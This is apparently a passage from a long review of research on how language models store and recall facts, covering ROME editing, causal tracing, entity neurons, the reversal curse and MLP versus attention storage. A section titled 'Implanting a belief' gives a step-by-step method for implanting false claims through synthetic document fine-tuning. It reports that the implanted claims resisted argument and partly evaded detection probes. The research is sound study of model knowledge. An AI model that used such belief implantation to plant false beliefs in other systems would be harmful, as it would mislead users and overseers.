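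They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring one MLP layer's contribution at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

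Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of a subject and output its properties. To test this, they tried to change a fact by editing one matrix, W, in one of these layers, a method they named ROME (rank-one model editing). In ROME, a key is the pattern of activity across all of a layer's neurons when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, rather than a single row of K. The value is the vector that the layer adds in response. W, the layer's second matrix, turns each key into its value.

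An edit has to give the new key k\* the new value v\* and disturb other keys as little as possible. The solution to this least-squares problem is

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The first bracket is the correction, which is the wanted value minus the value the layer gives now. The rest determines how much of the correction each key receives. C measures how often keys point in each direction in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia.

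A small case shows what the formula does. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that at first every key comes out unchanged. Let k\* = (1, 1) and v\* = (3, 1). Then:

- the layer currently returns (1, 1) for k\*, so the correction is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0);
- C⁻¹k\* is (1, 1), and its product with k\* is 1 + 1 = 2;
- the matrix to add is (2, 0)(1, 1)ᵀ / 2 = [[1, 1], [0, 0]];
- the new W is [[2, 1], [0, 1]].

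The key (1, 1) now gives (3, 1), as intended. The key (1, −1) is at right angles to k\* and still gives (1, −1). But (1, 0), which partly overlaps with k\*, now gives (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), an unintended change half the size of the correction. An edit about warfarin could similarly change what the network recalls about another blood thinner if the network's keys for the two drugs overlap.

The matrix C reduces the edit's effect on common directions. If C is [[4, 0], [0, 1]], meaning that the first direction is four times as common in ordinary text, the new W is [[1.4, 1.6], [0, 1]]. The key (1, 1) still gives (3, 1), but the output for (1, 0) now moves only to (1.4, 0). The output for the rarer key (0, 1) moves further, to (1.6, 1).

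In a real network, Meng and colleagues obtained k\* by averaging the activity at the end of the subject's name over 50 short random contexts. They found v\* by searching numerically for an output that made the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completed phrases like "Space Needle is a". They then tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 that they had built. A good edit should also work on reworded prompts and leave facts about similar subjects unchanged. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model gave the wanted answer a higher probability than the alternative. For similar subjects, the wanted answer is the true one.

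| GPT-2 XL | New statement | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| After fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| After ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After ROME edited a model to make Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. Its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. The edit therefore affected more than one sentence, since the model's text also reflected some consequences of the new claim. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted claims, but somewhat less fluent, than text from a model fine-tuned with limits on how far its weights could move.

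ROME edits an association in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is doesn't change its answer about Seattle's iconic landmark, so correcting both takes two edits. A successful edit is also weaker evidence of where a fact is stored than it seems, because *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that edits could work in layers other than the ones tracing identified.

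### How a model recalls one fact

A prompt like "Beats Music is owned by" gives the model a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the model has to supply the attribute (Apple). In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion weights. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it had completed correctly.

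Recall begins at the last token of the subject's name, before the model has read the relation. The early MLP layers add many attributes associated with Beats Music to that token's vector. To measure this, the researchers converted the vector into a ranking of tokens and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share grew from layer to layer and reached nearly half. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". Removing the contribution of ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share by about 88%, while removing attention's contribution cut it by less than 30%.

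The information there is more a loose set of associations than a list of facts. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The Wikipedia measure doesn't distinguish true attributes from words that merely appear in the same article.

The words "is owned by" then have to influence the last position, where the model produces the answer. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the other words over a range of layers. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject's name cut the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking attention to the name cut it by up to 60%. The effect of blocking the words outside the name peaked at lower layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

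At this point the last position encodes, roughly, that the next word should name an owner. Attention in the upper layers uses this to extract "Apple" from the information gathered at "Music". In 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the top token in at least one attention layer's output was the model's final answer. The attribute had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting it rather than copying the strongest association.

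Attention layers also seem to store some facts. When attention extracted the answer, the weights of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) linked part of the subject's name directly to the answer in 30% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. MLP layers extracted the answer in 31% of the GPT-2 XL prompts. So even in these older models, the roles of attention and MLP layers were only roughly separate.

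*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later research in which several mechanisms each contribute to the right answer. It also cites a study in which researchers isolated information about the relation and inserted it into a different prompt. Reusing this information would let a model combine the same request for an owner with any company it knows about.

Some newer models rely more on attention than the GPT models did. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models. In the GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers mattered most at the subject's last token. In the Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. The evidence from Qwen is mixed. Cutting off attention's influence on the restored activations had little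 effect, and only a more direct test, which removed the output of several neighboring attention layers at once, confirmed the result. The four models that the paper covers in detail have at most 1.5 billion weights.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how many layers a model needs to recall one fact. They tested 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they passed the vector for her name through a few chosen layers and filled in the rest with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the chosen layers were enough. The smallest sets they found averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the starting vector, and often skipped layers.

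In about 80% of cases the search also found a different set of layers that worked, usually deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues call the view that particular MLP layers store particular facts "simplistic and misleading". The redundancy might explain why editing can succeed in places where tracing finds little. The researchers caution that the network may not use these backup routes when it runs normally. They treated each layer as a single unit, including its attention, so the results don't show how much attention and MLP layers each contribute.

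By the test of place, then, a fact has at best a loose address: a few layers, mostly early, with substitutes elsewhere.

### Cells for people and places

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", single neurons that respond to one particular person or thing. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for something similar in seven language models. They took 200 well-known entities, such as Barack Obama and Paris, and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name in phrases like "The origin of Donald Trump". After adjusting for each neuron's usual activity, they ranked the neurons by

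S = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation of activation)

which favors neurons that respond to a name strongly and about equally in different phrases. The top neuron for each entity was its candidate entity cell. In Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, 99% of these cells were in the first six of 28 layers, though the method could have picked any layer.

The suppression test multiplied a cell's activation by a negative number. At −3 times the normal activation, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 cells passed this kind of test. Multiplying by −3 removes a cell's normal contribution and also pushes the vector in the opposite direction. The test therefore shows that a cell can block recall, but not that recall needs the cell.

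In the second test, the researchers tried to make the model recall facts about an entity without naming it. They replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to an average over many entities, and then activated one entity's cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time. With the average vector alone, or with another entity's cell, the figure was 1.8%. Activating one cell usually worked as well as activating several.

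The 63.3% is probably too high, because the researchers tried several strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and kept the best one. They also counted only the first token of each answer and chose each cell using just two prompts. Even so, the contrast with the wrong cell is hard to explain unless the cells carry something specific to the entity.

An entity cell seems to work more like an index entry that later layers use to look up details than like a stored fact, since activating the Obama cell helps with different questions about him. That fits the finding that a single fact involves several layers. Qwen2.5 7B usually used the same cell for "Barack Obama" under misspellings, for "FBI" and its full name, and for "Paris" in several scripts, which suggests that the cells respond to who or what the text is about and not just to its spelling. But in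 the researchers' list of cells, the football club Atlético de Madrid shares a cell with the city of Madrid, and Helen of Troy shares one with Troy, which may be because the names end in the same word.

Yona and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B. Both versions had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. Post-training changes how a model behaves toward users, but here it left the routes to these facts nearly unchanged. The comparison covers only famous entities in one model, and it can't detect smaller changes in what the model does with a fact after finding it.

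The entity-cell result replicates poorly in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B and in Mistral 7B, 40 cells passed the suppression test, but only 5 of those 40 also passed the test with X. In OLMo 7B, 23 of 37 did, although suppressing a cell also harmed recall of other entities. It isn't clear why the results are so clean in Qwen2.5. Choe and colleagues found that early attention mattered more than MLP layers in a smaller Qwen2.5 model. That finding and the entity-cell result can both be right if attention has to assemble a name before a neuron can respond to it.

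### A key-value pair is a conditional rule

A key-value pair can store a behavioral disposition as well as a fact, because it is a general rule that pushes the output in some direction when a pattern appears. The pattern doesn't have to be a name, and the push doesn't have to be toward a true statement. In the Wikipedia model that Geva and colleagues studied in 2020, one neuron's value favored "each", and a passage describing how bees and wasps resemble each other activated its key. Another neuron's value favored "part", and a passage ending "in large" activated its key. These are habits of English phrasing. A key that responded to any medicine, paired with a value that raised the probability of "Ask your doctor", would form a disposition to warn, in the same format as the link between Beats Music and Apple.

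ROME's calculation also doesn't depend on whether the stored association is a fact. In the worked example, nothing about (3, 1) marks it as one. *CounterMoral* (2026) reports an experiment that applied ROME to moral judgments in GPT-2 XL, using the last token of a phrase describing an action where Meng and colleagues had used the end of a subject's name. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same key-value formula for neurons that help models do sums, which is a skill rather than a fact. Dai and colleagues wrote that they studied facts because facts are easy to evaluate, and that their method would also work for other kinds of knowledge.

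There is a more general reason to expect this. Training adjusts a matrix W a little at a time. Each adjustment is the product of a correction e and the input x that produced the error, so after many steps

W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + …

where W₀ is the matrix before training. For a new input x the layer therefore computes

Wx = W₀x + e₁(x₁·x) + e₂(x₂·x) + …

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* shows that in any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, every past input acts as a key and the correction made for it acts as the value. When the layer receives a new input, each correction is weighted by how closely the new input resembles the old one. This is true whether the training examples taught the model capital cities or taught it to apologize.

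Facts and dispositions could still differ in how broad their keys are. The association for Beats Music responds to one company, while a habit of warning might respond to hundreds of drugs. But some facts are broad, such as the fact that metals conduct electricity, and some dispositions are narrow, such as refusing to discuss one particular person. A network that stores its facts as key-value associations may or may not store its dispositions the same way. To show a difference in form, researchers would have to examine the dispositions too and find something other than patterns that trigger outputs.

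## Is a stored fact more than a habit of completing certain sentences?

A child who says "Dublin" whenever someone says "The capital of Ireland is" may know a fact or may only have memorized the phrase. A teacher could find out by asking which country has Dublin as its capital, or whether the capital of Ireland is Cork. In a database, every query about the capital reads the same record. If a transformer stored facts this way, changing a fact once would change every answer that depends on it, and a model that could use the fact for one purpose could use it for any purpose it had the skill for.

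### Neurons that follow the wording

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sharply criticizes the view that a few "knowledge neurons" in the MLP layers store facts. The researchers applied the method for finding these neurons to grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences in which a word such as "those" has to agree with a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". In BERT, one neuron scored highly for both "this" and "that", and another for both "these" and "those". Suppressing them shifted the probabilities of singular and plural words. Agreement between "those" and "horses" isn't a fact about the world, so finding a few neurons that influence a model's word choice doesn't show that they hold knowledge.

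Niu and colleagues also tested whether edits carry over to logically equivalent statements. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also output Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. A model that gives toothaches as something dentists treat should also give tooth pain. The editing method ROME did badly on both tests. Earlier researchers had tested facts that follow from an edit. After changing Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, they asked which city he had studied in. Editing methods succeeded on about 50% of such questions, compared with about 90% of questions that only reworded the edited fact. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which fall short of knowledge.

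The grammar result is weak evidence against stored facts, since a key-value pair can hold a rule of grammar and a capital city equally well. The failed edits are stronger evidence, but they concern facts that researchers inserted into a network. Facts the network learned in training might be better connected.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, looked at facts of that kind. They took several wordings of each fact, searched for the influential neurons separately for each wording, and computed a consistency score:

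score = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

If one wording yields neurons a, b and c and another yields c, d and e, the score is 1/5, or 0.2. The researchers set a cutoff and called facts below it inconsistent. Three methods of finding the neurons agreed on this label for 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. The exact cutoff is not very important, because even the "consistent" facts in Llama 3 had an average score below 0.2, compared with about 0.03 for the inconsistent ones.

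Chen and colleagues then erased facts by setting neurons to zero. When they erased the neurons for one wording of a fact in Llama 3 8B, the erasure carried over to other wordings with a score of only 0.04 out of 1 for inconsistent facts and 0.30 for consistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings at once raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text and lowered the score for preserving unrelated answers from 0.90 to 0.50. The researchers propose that neurons belong to a query rather than to a fact, with attention helping to select which neurons respond, and call this query localization.

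The original search for knowledge neurons kept only neurons that recurred across wordings, so it discarded this variation. But some of it may be noise. If many neurons have nearly the same effect, a slight change in wording can push one above the cutoff and another below it.

### One fact in several formats

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) changed what the model had to do with the fact, rather than only the wording of the request. They used six formats: a sentence to continue, a blank to fill, an open question, a multiple-choice question, a multiple-choice question that asks for a wrong answer, and a statement to judge true or false.

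The developers of the OLMo models publish copies saved during training, so Elhelo and colleagues could see when each of 230 facts became available in each format. If every format reads the same store, then

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t))

Here E(f, t) is the first saved copy of the model that reliably gives fact f in format t, E(f, other) is the first that gives f in any other format, and E(t) is the first that can handle format t. If the model can correctly complete "The capital of France is" from copy 20 onward and can do multiple choice from copy 35 onward, it should pick Paris in a multiple-choice question by copy 35.

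In the 7-billion-weight model, 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases missed this deadline. In the 32-billion-weight model, 50.3% did. A stricter standard for "reliably" cut the larger model's figure to 33.5%. The test counted a model as able to handle a format once it got a quarter of the facts right. That is a low bar, so some misses probably happened because the model was unsteady at multiple choice, not because it couldn't reach the fact.

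When a model first had a fact in a format that requires producing the answer, the fact appeared on time in most other formats in 40% to 90% of cases. The range was 3% to 42% when the first format only required recognizing the answer, for example by picking Paris from a list of four cities, which takes less knowledge than naming it.

To see whether the formats depend on different parts of the network, Elhelo and colleagues turned to four finished models from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. For each fact in each format, they trained a mask, which is a set of on-off switches for every MLP neuron and attention head. The training looked for a small set of components with these properties:

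- It is necessary. Setting the components to zero pushes the probability of the right answer down to chance.
- It is sufficient. The researchers replace "France" with meaningless letters, so the model can't answer, and then insert the activations that these components had on the original question. The answer comes back.
- It is specific. Neither step affects the same fact in another format, or another fact in the same format.

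Such sets appeared throughout. For the official languages of countries in OLMo 2 7B, zeroing a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and on everything else by at most 8%. Inserting the saved activations restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the meaningless letters. Results were less consistent in the largest model, which has 27 billion weights, with drops of 10% to 93%.

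The search rewarded specificity, so it would find separable parts even in a network that shares much between formats. Sufficiency also doesn't prove that a set stores the fact. The saved activations come from a run in which earlier layers had already processed the word "France", so a late component might only pass along what shared layers had retrieved. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that weights outside their sets may contribute. The result does rule out the simplest database picture, in which each fact has one record that every question depends on in the same way.

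Written reasoning partly makes up for this division. When Gemma 2 9B had to name a landmark's country immediately, zeroing the components for a format cut its accuracy in that format by 20% to 72%. When it could reason in writing first, the loss was 12% to 30%. Reasoning also made the model more vulnerable to the loss of components for other formats. Zeroing the most important set from another format cut accuracy by at most 8% for immediate answers and by 11% to 31% for reasoned ones. A model that reasons in writing apparently reaches the fact by more than one route. Tests of immediate answers may therefore understate how available facts are to current models, which often reason before they answer.

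### Facts that run in one direction

The best-known sign that stored facts are habits is the reversal curse, named by Berglund, Tong and colleagues in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it answered incorrectly when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. As *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) points out, the model plainly knew both names and understood how mothers relate to sons.

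Famous people appear in training text in many ways, so Berglund and colleagues also fine-tuned models on invented celebrities. One training sentence was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when a prompt began with the description, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

Researchers have to choose reversals with care, because swapping the two ends of a sentence can change what it claims. A model that learns that every whale is a mammal shouldn't be marked wrong for not inferring that every mammal is a whale. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test through the inverse relation, so that "is the mother of" pairs with "is the child of".

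*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated word order from the meaning of the relation and traced the failures to word order, not to a poor grasp of inverse relations. When training included both orders, forward and reverse accuracy became almost equal. Models can also fail to use information flexibly when it is in the weights, even though they use the same information flexibly when it is in the prompt.

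The reversal curse still holds for ordinary training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on facts stated in one direction, along with many other facts stated in both directions so that it could learn that the relation is reversible. Its accuracy on the reversed questions was still near zero. Two other training methods did better. One hides words anywhere in a sentence and has the model fill them in, which is how BERT learns. A version of BERT trained this way correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about fictional celebrities and 60.2% of those about nonsense words. The other places a copy of the sentence with gaps before the full sentence, and Gemma trained this way correctly answered 45.0% and 16.7% of the same two sets. With both methods, accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed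 question would later ask for.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the MLP layers of the models that had learned to reverse facts. If a model stored a fact once and used it in both directions, its activations for the fact and its reverse should be close together, but they were far apart. A linear probe also couldn't distinguish the shift in activations from a fact to its reverse from the shift to certain other facts, such as unrelated ones in Gemma. The models had apparently stored the reversed facts separately. The models were small, and a linear probe would miss a more complicated link between a fact and its reverse.

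A network of key-value associations should behave this way. "Daphne Barrington" is the key and the film is its value, so storing that pair doesn't let the network look up her name from the film.

### Where an edit can go

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact where causal tracing located it worked about as well as editing elsewhere in the network. If each fact were stored in a single place, edits there should work best. Causal tracing may show where information passes on its way to an answer, but it is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

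In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to install 1,000 new facts in Llama 3 8B by fine-tuning one part of the model at a time. In each of its 32 layers, they fine-tuned the whole layer, its attention, its MLP layer, or one of two matrices within the MLP layer, for a total of 160 places. They did the same with two other models of similar size. Almost every place worked nearly perfectly, including attention, but how well the edits carried over to rewordings varied. They carried over best when made in the early layers, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25.

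Training puts the correction into whichever weights it is free to change, so this result shows where a fact can be stored, not where the network's original facts are stored. A successful edit also proves little when it is tested on a single prompt. In one of Yang and colleagues' setups, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer to 99.9% of the edited prompts but to only 35.4% of the rewordings.

### Implanting a belief

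Direct editing usually teaches a model only to complete a particular sentence. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies how to insert claims that behave like knowledge from pretraining. It measures "belief depth" by whether the model uses a claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly, maintains it under scrutiny and argument, and represents it in its activations the way it represents true statements.

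The method that did best is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. One of the false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The procedure goes as follows:

1. The researchers write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
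2. A language model proposes kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then ideas for each kind. It writes the documents, criticizes them and revises them.
3. The researchers put a short tag in front of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions the model brings up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. They fine-tune a finished chat model to predict the text, as in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

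The model learned the claim from documents that look nothing like a chatbot conversation, so if it acts on the claim in conversation, it has transferred the claim to a different format.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared training on documents with a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written by another model, and with AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME. To test the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and another model judged which temperature the answers fitted. Except for the most absurd claims, the answers mostly fitted the false claim after prompting or document training, but they mostly didn't after AlphaEdit. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, since the researchers had to break a story of several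 paragraphs into single-sentence edits. But that limitation is the one that matters here, because a fact with consequences is more than a list of sentences.

The researchers challenged both prompted models and models trained on documents. They told each model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a passage stating the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes argued back with details from the documents. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, barely weakened the implanted claims.

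The evidence from inside the network is mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, and these probes mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false. But claims that came only from a prompt also passed this test, and the model gave those up when argued with, so passing is weak evidence. In a harder test, probes trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods caught most of them, but missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about earlier events. The probes may have detected the others by the odd style of the documents used to implant them rather than by anything like doubt.

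Training instilled claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on documents saying that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. This model fits well into Schwitzgebel's category of cases between believing and not believing.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, a follow-up from November 2026, tried to instill claims just as deeply without training on each one. The researchers fine-tuned a model on documents while showing it the matching claim in its system prompt, so that it would learn to treat any claim there as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model still abandoned the claims when someone pushed back over several turns. The claims were weaker than those trained into the weights with documents.

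### Learning a fact and learning to use it

Slocum and colleagues attribute much of their method's success to the variety of its documents, since paraphrases of one description generalized less well. A simpler experiment helps explain why. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, invented 10,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, always giving the birth date, birth city, university, job, employer and blood type in that order. They also wrote questions and answers about half of the people, then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B in two ways. The two-stage version learned all the biographies before the questions, while the mixed version learned both together in random order.

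Both versions could reproduce at least 97% of the biographical facts when given the preceding text. On questions about the other 5,000 people, who appeared only in biographies in the training data, the two-stage model got 35.9% right and the mixed model 74.7%. The experiment builds on an earlier study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, which found 9.7% and 88.6% respectively.

The two-stage model got 78.9% of birth dates right but only 16.4% of employers, which come fifth in the biography. The mixed model got 64.8% of employers right. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared the activations just before the answer in a biography with those just before the answer to a question. In the two-stage model, these differed a good deal when the model had read the whole biography up to that point, but hardly at all when it had read only the relevant sentence. The model had learned to produce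 a job title at the end of a long passage about a person, and a short question didn't put it in the same internal state. In the mixed model the two states were much closer, so it could also use what it had stored for the biography to answer the question.

### What a fact needs beyond a habit

Philosophers have tried to say what knowledge could amount to in such a system. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, a notion she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. It falls between two extremes. An old-fashioned expert system knows a rule explicitly, because the rule is in its database. A pet classifier that never makes a mistake merely conforms to the rule "slitted pupils mean cat", and it conforms equally to "pointy ears mean cat" if every cat in the data has both. Tacit knowledge requires that something inside the system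 really does the work that the rule describes. Davies set three conditions:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something, as a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and the answer "Paris" do.
- Causal systematicity: one internal mechanism handles all the inputs that share a meaning. A network that memorized each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately would fail, even if it always answered "Paris".
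- Syntactic structure: inputs that share a meaning also share an internal feature that sets off the common mechanism.

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet the condition of syntactic structure, because the activations for "coffee" differ a little between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes the condition so that inputs with similar meanings only need similar vectors. Her evidence for causal systematicity is ROME, whose edits mostly carried over to rewordings and mostly left other facts unchanged. She calls this evidence preliminary and cites Hase and colleagues' finding as a reason for caution.

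ROME writes its change at the end of the subject's name, in a layer that every sentence about the Eiffel Tower passes through. A strong enough signal there would change the answer to all of them, even if the network had kept separate entries in later layers. So an edit can carry over to other sentences because they share a route through the network, which doesn't show that they share a stored fact. Query localization and the results of Elhelo and colleagues suggest that causal systematicity holds only within families of similar prompts, which share a mechanism, while other uses of the same fact rely on different ones.

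In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities, and ask how it relates to the "worldly" knowledge of human agents. In their view, a model that produces suitable answers may have inferred the structure of a task, and this structure may reflect the things in the world that the task is about. Goddu, Noë and Thompson object in *LLMs don't know anything* that this treats a language model as an agent when it is only a model. If they are right, no test described here could show that a network knows anything. It would still matter whether the information in its weights can be used in only one way or in many. Instrumental knowledge suits that question because a model can have one ability without another, such as picking a capital from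 a list without being able to name it.

A stored fact is more than a habit to the extent that a model can use it in ways it was not trained on, and that changing the fact changes those uses too. Many facts in current models meet this standard only partly. They carry over to most rewordings and some formats, but a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A" unless the training text also stated the fact in that order. Whether a claim survives an argument is a less useful test, because habits can be stubborn too, and someone who reasons well should drop a false claim about cake temperatures when an opponent points out the contradictions.

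A network can meet the standard without a special kind of storage. Zhang and colleagues used the same biographies and the same network in both versions of their experiment. In one version, the employer's name became attached to the internal state that follows four particular sentences, while in the other it became attached to a state that a plain question could also produce.

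## Do facts, skills and behaviors depend on different parts of the network?

Even if a stored fact is tied to particular uses, facts as a group could still rely on different weights from skills and dispositions. Showing this requires a comparison, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 made one by applying the same test to different kinds of learning in the same network. They give fairly good evidence that facts and skills rely on different parts of the network to different degrees, but weaker evidence about dispositions, which few of the experiments measured.

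### Training one kind of weight at a time

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) based their question in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* on the studies of amnesia and Parkinson's disease, in which each group of patients kept an ability that the other had lost. They trained a small transformer with 25 million weights on two tasks.

One task was to memorize 196,000 random strings of 64 tokens each, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. No rule predicts the next token of such a string, so the network can continue it only from memory, and this makes it possible to count what the network has stored. Someone guessing blindly among 2,048 tokens lacks log₂ 2048 = 11 bits of information. If the network gives the right token a probability of 1/2, only one bit is missing, so the network must hold the other ten. For a whole string, starting from its second token, the stored amount is

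max(0, 63 × 11 + log₂ p₂ + log₂ p₃ + … + log₂ p₆₄)

where p₂ is the probability that the network gives to the correct second token, and so on.

The other task was to search a graph, a set of points joined by links. The prompt listed the links among 32 points and named a start and a target, and the network had to write out, in order, the links that a search would follow. Breadth-first search looks at every point one step away before it goes further. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can and then backs up. The test graphs were new, so the network had to carry out the search rather than recall an answer.

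The researchers first trained the whole network on the strings and on breadth-first search. The network traced 93.25% of the test graphs without a mistake and stored 3.6 bits per weight, roughly the most that a network of this kind can hold. They then taught it either depth-first search or a new set of strings, each time freezing all but one kind of weight.

Two of the three kinds were attention matrices. The query and key matrices compute the relevance scores that determine which earlier tokens a position draws on. The value and output matrices determine what information moves from those tokens and how it enters the vector. (These keys and values are different from the ones in an MLP layer.) The third kind was the MLP layers.

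| Weights trained | Depth-first search, accuracy | New strings, bits per trained weight | Old strings kept after learning the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 91.2% | 1.54 | 54% |
| Value-output | 91.2% | 2.30 | 19% |
| MLP | 90.5% | 2.80 | 28% |
| MLP, a random subset the size of query-key | about 86% | 2.70 | 39% |

Attention weights learned the search better and MLP weights stored strings better. This is a double dissociation, but the difference in storage is stronger than the difference in search. Query-key weights stored little more than half as much per weight as MLP weights did, while the search results differed by only 0.7 percentage points. The MLP layers had an advantage in the search comparison because they contain 15.7 million weights, against 4.2 million for each pair of attention matrices. When the researchers let only about a quarter of the MLP weights change, the search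 gap grew to about five points. Even so, every part of the network learned both tasks to some extent.

### Why the old strings disappeared

Learning depth-first search also made the network lose some of the strings it had already stored. Retraining the value-output weights made it lose about four-fifths of its old strings, even though those weights store less than the MLP weights do. Retraining the query-key weights taught the search equally well, but the network lost less than half of its old strings.

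Peng and colleagues explain this by distinguishing storage from access. To test the idea, they trained a network only on random strings, reset one kind of weight to random values, retrained the whole network on a tenth of the strings, and measured how much it could recall of the rest. One random string can't be inferred from another, so anything the network recovered must have survived in the weights that weren't reset. When the network had relatively few strings to memorize, it recovered 42% of the information after a reset of the query-key weights and 35% after a reset of the value-output weights. It recovered nothing after a reset of the MLP layers. The strings were stored in the MLP layers, and attention helped the network access them.

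On the key-value account, this could happen because value-output weights help write the patterns that MLP keys respond to. After retraining, the old keys may no longer match, even though their values are still in place. If so, a little of the old data should restore most of the lost information. When the researchers mixed 1% of the old strings into the training data for depth-first search, the network kept 76% of its stored information after value-output training and 56% after MLP training. Most of the information that value-output training seemed to erase was therefore still stored but could not be retrieved.

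The evidence for MLP storage is clearest when the network has few strings to store. With more strings, recovery after an attention reset fell to a few percent. Access may be harder to rebuild when there are more strings, and attention also seems to store a little once the MLP layers are full.

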